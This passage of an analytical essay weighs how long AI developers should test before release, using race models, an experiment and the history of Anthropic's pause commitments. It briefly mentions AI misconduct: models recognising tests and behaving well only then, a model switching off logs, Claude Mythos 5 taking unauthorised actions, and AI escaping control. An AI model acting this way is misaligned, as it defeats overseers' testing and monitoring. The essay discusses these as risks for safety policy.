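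Heidecke's defence of shorter testing could be right, depending on which faults the faster tools can find. Suppose testers find a particular fault at a constant rate of r per week, so the probability of finding it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−rt). If r is 0.1, they will find it about 93% of the time in 26 weeks but only about 10% of the time in one week. A tool that does the same work 26 times as fast would find it as often in one week as the slower tools would in 26.

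OpenAI can speed up several of its testing methods without dropping any tests by adding computers, which can run thousands of tests side by side. For GPT-6 Astra, it combined automated attacks with regression tests, which check whether old ways of defeating the safeguards work again. It also ran simulations based on its staff's coding traffic.

Finding some faults takes people and time. An expert has to talk to a model for a while before noticing anything odd in its manner, and has to think of a new kind of danger before anyone can automate a test for it. If half of serious faults are like this and the other half are suited to the fast tool, a one-week test will find about 51% of all serious faults, compared with 93% for the old 26-week test. The company could truthfully say that its tools now do six months of work in a week, yet the test would miss nearly half of the faults. Faster tools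 also help less if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, because repeating a test will not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

Finding more faults improves a decision only if the people in charge would act on them. Testing was clearly short for both the 2024 launch and o3, but there is no public evidence that longer tests would have changed either release. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had the warning and launched anyway. Testing can still stop a release at a company that has been launching models within weeks of each other, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases make it plausible that haste leads to worse AI releases, but they don't show how often it does.

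A study like Carpenter's would be much stronger evidence. He and his colleagues could compare many drugs because the FDA recorded the date of each approval and any later withdrawals and warnings. Nobody has assembled a similar record for AI models that lists the time spent on tests, the planned launch date and the serious problems that emerged later. Press reports cannot replace such a record, because journalists are more likely to hear from staff who thought a launch was rushed than from staff who thought it went well.

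Even with a complete record, researchers might need years to tell whether haste leads to worse release decisions. If 5% of unhurried releases and 15% of rushed ones were mistakes, they would need about 140 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers will have to decide how much time to protect long before then, and for now the measurements from drug approval and structural biology are the best guide to the effects of haste.

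## What does a developer lose by waiting?

A developer that delays a release nearly always loses some sales. It loses far more if a rival overtakes it and second place is worth little, just as a president has more reason to launch nuclear missiles early if an incoming attack would destroy most of them. Formal models of AI races suggest that developers may rush even when all of them would prefer to go slowly, mainly because each expects the others to go ahead, so mistaken beliefs about rivals can cause a rush that no developer wanted.

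### How an AI release differs from a missile launch

Developers and nuclear planners both fear a move by a rival whose plans they cannot see. Both have to rely on incomplete evidence, such as benchmark scores or rumours for developers and radar signals for nuclear planners, and a wrong decision can do grave harm.

A developer has weeks to decide, while a president deciding whether to launch missiles has minutes. That is long enough to repeat a test, bring in an outside expert or find out whether a rumour is true. A developer's losses also build up gradually. If it releases two weeks late, it loses two weeks of sales and some customers, who may come back, whereas a missile destroyed in its silo is lost all at once. Anthropic, for example, delayed its first Claude model by six months, and the delay did not decide who won the race.

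Release decisions recur, so a developer that loses one round can win the next. But the risks also accumulate with each release. If each one carried a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 releases would be about 40%. Withdrawing a hosted model limits the harm from only some of these mistakes.

These differences mostly make waiting easier for a developer than for a president, but the way harm spreads can make it harder. A president who launched by mistake would bring retaliation on his own country, whereas most of the damage from a model that helps criminals falls on people other than its developer. In the worst case, such as an AI system escaping human control, the disaster would also strike careful developers, so waiting would not protect a developer from a rival that went ahead.

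### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A developer should wait if the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the revenue and position it expects to lose. The expected harm avoided is p × H, as in the earlier rule for an extra week of tests: the chance of finding a decisive fault times the harm averted. A close rival adds a second cost to the lost revenue, R. If q is the chance that the delay lets the rival release first, and V the loss from coming second, the developer should wait if

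p × H > R + q × V.

In the earlier invented meeting, two more weeks of tests would avoid $100 million of expected harm and cost the developer $40 million in sales. Suppose that coming second would cost it another $300 million, and that its estimate of the time until the rival's release could be wrong by up to half in either direction, with every date in that range equally likely. A rival release expected in three months (13 weeks) would then come in 6.5 to 19.5 weeks, and one expected in two weeks would come in one to three weeks.

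| | Three-month lead | Two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $100 million | $100 million |
| Revenue lost | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance that the delay lets the rival go first | 0% | 50% |
| Expected loss of position | $0 | $150 million |
| Total expected loss | $40 million | $190 million |
| Better choice | Wait two weeks | Do not wait two weeks |

With the longer lead, the rival cannot overtake the developer during the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a lead gives a developer time because a follower has to close the gap before it can pull ahead.

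Even with the two-week lead, the developer should delay release by one week if one week of tests finds half as many faults as two. The tests would avoid $50 million of expected harm, and the delay would cost only $20 million because the rival needs at least one week. The full two-week delay would be worthwhile if coming second cost less than $120 million instead of $300 million.

The calculation so far assumes that the developer counts all the harm. If it counts only a tenth, the expected harm avoided falls to $10 million for the developer, and it will refuse to wait two weeks even with a three-month lead. Society would judge the delay differently because it suffers all the harm and loses little when customers switch companies, unless the rival's model is more dangerous. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how long a developer should give defenders early access before a general release,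 similarly finds that the developer may choose a shorter period than would be best for society.

A close rival can also reduce the benefit of waiting. If the danger is a fault in one model, such as a habit of switching off logs, fixing it helps whatever the rival does. But if the danger is an ability to break into computers, attackers may soon get the same ability from someone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish their repairs in time:

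μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the weekly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the weekly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in weeks. Suppose defenders need eight weeks on average and the developer holds the model back for 12 weeks. If attackers need 13 weeks on average to find a substitute, the defenders have a 56% chance of finishing in time. If attackers need only two weeks, the chance falls to 20%, and a longer delay would barely improve it.

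### Why might rivals race towards a danger they share?

The waiting rule treats the rival's release date as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that respond to one another. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by dropping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

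A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

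s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ / e.

If the leader's lead (Δ) is 0.2 and its rival's hostility (e) is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger or its rival is less hostile.

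In the model, more information can also make a race more dangerous. For two teams with e equal to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities, the risk rises to 67%. Information adds risk because a team that discovers a close competitor has a strong reason to cut its precautions.

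In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager challenge two of the assumptions behind this result: that the most capable team always wins when precautions are equal, and that only the winner's precautions matter. In their model, luck also influences the outcome. When luck matters a lot, a small advantage is not worth the added risk, so even teams that know they are close stay cautious. Full information is the most dangerous case only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a lead is less decisive, full information can reduce the danger, partly by correcting a team's false belief that it is behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

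Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Two players must decide whether to deploy first. AGI is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π, and the follower gets a share S of that value. Deployment costs the leader I, and a disaster costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

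leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

However large D becomes, this threshold stays the same. But the leader can expect to gain from the deployment itself only if

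V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

If π is 0.8, I is $10 billion, D is $500 billion and S is zero, each player wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but can expect to profit from it only above $137.5 billion. Between those values, each rushes to deploy at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find, using a different model, that above a certain market size firms race to AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

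Tan's model also predicts that a serious but survivable warning disaster would change little by itself. Suppose an accident convinces both players that D is $1,000 billion instead of $500 billion. The value needed for an expected profit rises to $262.5 billion, but the value at which the players rush to deploy stays at $12.5 billion. The accident could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own model is safer. If a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by a tenth of D, and the accident doubles that reduction from $50 billion to $100 billion.

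Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate. In the standoff, waiting avoids disaster, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. An AI developer that waits still faces disaster if its rival deploys a dangerous system.

This conclusion assumes that somebody is about to deploy. The model compares going first with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. A warning disaster might convince each player that the other had become more cautious, and D would then count in favour of waiting. The disaster could also lower their estimate of π. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would double the threshold for rushing, to $25 billion, which is still far too low to prevent a bad deployment.

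The assumption that the follower gets nothing is also strong. If the follower's share, S, were 0.4, the threshold for rushing would rise from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion, and at 0.5 neither player would have a reason to go first. Scientists who lose a race to publish usually still get credit, and AI companies that release second still find customers. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could give its owner military and economic dominance.

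There is some evidence that incidents can slow a developer down. OpenAI, for example, paused training after its disclosure about government websites, but it was also under political pressure and was not giving up a prize like the one in Tan's model.

### When can rivals slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include the option that Tan leaves out. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, but after that a disaster may end both firms' profits. Pacing means keeping level with the safety research.

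A firm with capability A₁, facing a rival with capability A₂, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If the firms start level, both do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

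λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety research moves at half speed. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Pacing is therefore better for both if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above 5%.

A firm that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to slow down. If it is slightly ahead, it can reduce the danger for a while by slowing until the rival catches up, but it gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth. Slowing is worthwhile only if the risk is above (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. If the risk is between 5% and 10%, the same two firms could end up either pacing or racing. Both are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan if the other keeps to its own.

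Pacing also depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, before a rival can observe a new model. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep pacing only if L is so short that this lead isn't worth racing for.

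In the example above, with future profits discounted at 12% a year, pacing still works if cheating takes up to about three years to detect, provided the disaster risk is 6% a year. If the risk is 5.2%, the limit is about seven months. Firms that see little benefit in pacing therefore need to detect cheating much sooner. The limits are also shorter if the technology and profits grow faster.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag. If two firms are level and one expects the other to race, slowing down would cost the first firm profits without reducing the danger, because its rival would still push ahead of the safety research. Better monitoring can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms will choose it.

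Trust matters for the same reason. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which stopping is permanent and each firm would stop if it knew the other would too. But each suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes.

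At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the model's assumption that each firm would rather stop if the others did, though neither had to act on what he said.

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume only two firms, and that both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a developer that puts the yearly risk at 1% may see no reason to slow down even if its rivals put it at 10%.

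### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company, and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round.

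Safe development moved a participant forward one step, and Unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

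| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two participants who always chose Unsafe would tie and each keep 5% of the prize on average, while two who always chose Safe would each keep half. Participants in this group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

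Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. They had also expected that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

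The results about rivals came from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting explanations than confirming them. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to the opponent. When a separate analysis gave each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

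The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is less consistent. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This link was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the link seemed to disappear or even reverse.

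The experiment also does not test Tan's main idea, because a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, not companies with boards, safety teams and lawyers. Even so, the results make it plausible that a developer's precautions depend partly on what it thinks its rivals are doing. If so, a false report that one developer has cut its testing could lead others to cut theirs.

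### False alarms about rivals

The "missile gap" shows how long a mistaken belief about a rival can last. In 1959 and 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had a dangerous and growing lead in long-range missiles. American intelligence had projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. A September 1961 memo, published by the State Department, reported that estimates within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125 and that the official figure of 50 to 100 was probably too high. The new estimate that month, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25 launchers.

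The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the earlier forecasts as "reasonable, although erroneous" and credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting them. By then, two administrations had struggled to make policy around a Soviet advantage that did not exist. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the mistake also helped set arms race patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the agency's forecasts were not the only cause, although the CIA had an interest in saying so.

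Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because they could check other sensors. The United States took years to correct its mistaken belief in a missile gap because it at first had no reliable way to count Soviet launchers. A developer that hears a rumour about a rival often has similar difficulty checking it, because it cannot inspect the rival's unreleased models.

A developer can use the waiting rule to work out how sure it must be that its lead is short before it releases now. In the worked example, suppose it does not know whether its lead is two weeks or three months, and must either wait the full two weeks or release now. Let x be the chance that the lead is only two weeks. Waiting avoids $100 million of expected harm and costs $40 million plus x × $150 million, so the developer should release now only if x is above 40%.

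Suppose the developer hears a rumour that the rival is about to launch. Such rumours circulate 90% of the time when the rival is close and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the developer previously put the chance of a close rival at 10%, the rumour raises it to 25%, and the developer should still wait. If it started at 20%, the same rumour raises the chance to 43%, and the developer should release. A developer that is already nervous can therefore rush because of a rumour that wouldn't change a calmer developer's decision.

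AI benchmarks can produce a similar error. The lag of open-weight models described earlier appears to be 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on secret ones. It is not known whether any developer has rushed a release because of the smaller figure.

The error would matter little for a two-week delay, since the lead is far longer than that by either estimate, but it could change a decision about a six-month pause. A developer that relied on the public tests would expect to lose its entire lead, whereas the secret tests suggest that it would still be two to four months ahead.

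## Can a developer bind itself in advance to pause?

A developer can promise to pause, but under competitive pressure it has good reason to keep the promise only if breaking it would harm the developer more than pausing would. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026, citing the conduct of other developers. It paused several times later that year, although its new policy does not appear to have required these pauses.

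### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when someone makes it but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

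In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom to choose later. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire knows the army will fight. In the same way, a promise persuades others if they can see that breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

Suppose a developer promises to stop at a danger threshold until its safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, the developer gains $1.2 billion, because safety-minded customers and engineers prefer it to its rivals. It thinks it has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold with a rival three months behind, and otherwise expects never to reach it. If it does reach the threshold, a six-month pause would cost it $1.6 billion, after subtracting the avoided harm that the developer has reason to count. The expected cost of keeping the promise is therefore $0.8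 billion, which is less than the gain, so the developer makes the promise and intends to keep it.

When the developer later reaches the threshold, it has already received the $1.2 billion, so only the remaining costs matter. If it breaks its word, it will lose $600 million as some staff and customers leave.

| | Rival 12 months behind | Rival 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the pause | $500 million | $500 million |
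| Loss from being overtaken | $0 | $1,500 million |
| Harm avoided that the developer counts | −$400 million | −$400 million |
| Net cost of pausing | $100 million | $1,600 million |
| Cost of breaking the promise | $600 million | $600 million |
| Better choice for the developer | Pause | Continue |

The developer would keep its promise if the rival were a year behind but break it if the rival were close, which is when a pause is hardest. This can happen even if the developer made the promise honestly. If customers and engineers can work out the same figures, they will not believe the promise, and the developer will not receive the $1.2 billion. The developer would be better off if it could raise the cost of breaking the promise by more than $1 billion, because people would then believe it.

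### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

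To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote in the policy barred Anthropic from relaxing its protections because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It could relax them if the world became better defended. Anthropic did foresee loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

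Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the company's rules as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and the commitment to pause as perhaps their most notable aspect. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), which described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

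Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's plans for itself, which it intends to follow regardless of what others do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, however, Anthropic still promises to delay both development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

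Anthropic must delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this requirement lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company with a three-month lead would therefore have to delay for less than three months, even if the safety work took longer.

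Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction before it goes ahead. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

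Neither promise covers a rival that is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards, the case in the right-hand column of the table. The second promise is also hard to trigger. If each of four such competitors independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, all four would do so only about 41% of the time.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways past its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A public goal can put useful pressure on a company to do safety work, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if the work is late.

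After readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, an April revision confirmed that it could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither promise applies. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

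### Was the first promise ever binding?

Anthropic's main reason, given in version 3.0, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason in an interview with Time magazine. According to the summary in AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the company had decided that unilateral promises no longer made sense in such a competitive market.

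The argument has some force, since a pause by one company may reduce the danger very little if its rivals carry on. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The argument also assumes that the company would do more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it had never been bound because it could always revise the policy. He pointed to language warning that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also thought that voluntary policies could help by giving regulators tested practices to copy, even if the promises were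 not ironclad. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* supports this view, crediting such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Critics can accept Karnofsky's account of the wording and still object that, if the company could drop the promise once keeping it looked burdensome, it never protected anyone in the situation for which they wanted it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier essay about such promises, under which a developer would delay "if needed". The reader thought it would be strange if that had meant delaying only when other groups did too. The exchange also covered the essay's discussion of escape clauses and its warning that voluntary promises might restrain only responsible companies.

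The documents partly support both sides. Anthropic had the power to amend its policy from the beginning. Yet the 2023 emergency clause was much narrower than a general exception for careless competitors, and the footnote ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse. In October 2024, Anthropic added a wider exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

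A developer may also change its policy because it has learned something, which is different from time inconsistency. Anthropic said it had found its lists of required controls too rigid for future models, a problem it could discover only by using the lists. Competition is a weaker example because Anthropic had already considered it in 2023, though it may have learned since then that fewer companies and governments would follow its lead than it had hoped.

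The timing adds to the critics' suspicion, because Anthropic dropped the pledge as one of the triggers was getting close. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of misaligned models, and to pause only if it could not show this. The timing does not establish why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

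Anthropic does not seem to have lost much investor support by breaking with the pledge. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the company raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. The day before, a statement led by their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had criticised the company's risk-taking. The statement has over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Nobody can say how many customers or employees Anthropic would have kept by honouring the pledge, but the offering suggests that reputational damage alone is a weak penalty for a company in such demand.

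### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic still paused more than once after giving up the pledge. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei said the company had also held back Mythos for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

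*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The same threshold now defines a "highly capable" model. Once it is met, the policy calls for security research, close logging of AI development and tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic must pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors also applies, and with several American companies a few months apart, it would struggle to claim clear evidence that nobody else was near.

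On 30 November the company announced a pause anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also announced the delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He described the company's voluntary measures as steps it hoped to formalise over time.

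These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a loss that no rule requires, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the worked example. But the pauses were fairly short, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it wants. Customers and rivals still can't reliably predict what it would do if the safety work took a year.

### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

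Anthropic's competitors had already made their own promises depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

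The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. It recommends its measures to the whole industry and says that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It has no test like OpenAI's for deciding when rivals have done too little.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ in what happens when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI must keep its full safeguards until it can show that a rival has released something dangerous. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic may continue until it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind. Developers usually know little about one another's unreleased models, so these defaults will often apply. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect, although it concerns the level of safeguards and not a general duty to pause.

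OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. If OpenAI normally required safeguards that stopped 99% of attacks, and a rival released a similar model with safeguards that stopped 60%, safeguards that stopped 70% would still be "more protective" than the rival's. OpenAI would have to judge, while losing customers to the rival, whether the lower requirement added much to the overall risk.

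### What could make a promise hold?

A precise trigger makes it harder for a company to deny that the condition for a pause has been met. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, and it aimed to set thresholds that a model would reach well before it became dangerous. These specific requirements made small failures visible. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had not been designed to provide the planned safety margin.

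Anthropic's response shows why precise rules are hard to maintain. The company said the three extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also dropped the numerical margin because nobody could measure it reliably. Both changes were reasonable, but each gave the company more freedom. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that this hardly changed the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under that standard.

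Even a numerical trigger can leave room for argument. Anthropic's research threshold is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Zinner reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's August risk report and calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition on 8 July. The company acknowledged to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, so even an exact trigger might have fired too late.

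Requiring advance notice would stop a developer from abandoning a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. If developers had to announce any weakening six months ahead, the one that reached the threshold in the worked example would have its safeguards ready by the time the looser rule applied, so it would gain nothing by breaking the promise. But the board could vote to abolish the notice period, unless a law or a contract with an outsider prevented it.

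An outside certifier could decide whether the trigger had fired or the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. For now, Anthropic promises an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not assess the risk. Reviewers get 30 days and may publish their criticisms, but they can't stop anything. Reviews can still inform the public, as METR's did by revealing that Anthropic's published account had understated the acceleration. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could notice such problems sooner.

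A deposit that the developer would lose if it broke its promise could supply the missing penalty. The developer in the example already loses $600 million by breaking its promise, so it would pause if it also stood to lose a deposit of more than $1 billion. An independent party would have to hold the deposit and decide whether the developer had kept its word. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a similar penalty on a small scale in the Philippines, offering smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only about one in nine accepted, but the offer raised the pass rate among everyone who received it by about 3 percentage points. Companies differ from smokers, and a billion-dollar deposit would invite legal disputes, but the low take-up suggests that few developers would volunteer.

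California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises legally binding. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and the law bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A developer that quietly ignores its own rules therefore takes a legal risk, especially since the law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

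SB 53 does much less to prevent a developer from changing the rules. The company writes the framework, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law therefore requires an explanation after the change rather than advance notice, which would make the company wait. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in separate compliance documents, so withdrawing a pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy need not break the law. A fine of $1 million would also be negligible compared with the $1.6 billion that the developer in the example saves by continuing.

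Legal promises also last only as long as the law behind them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways than an existing proposal, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Rigid rules and escape clauses

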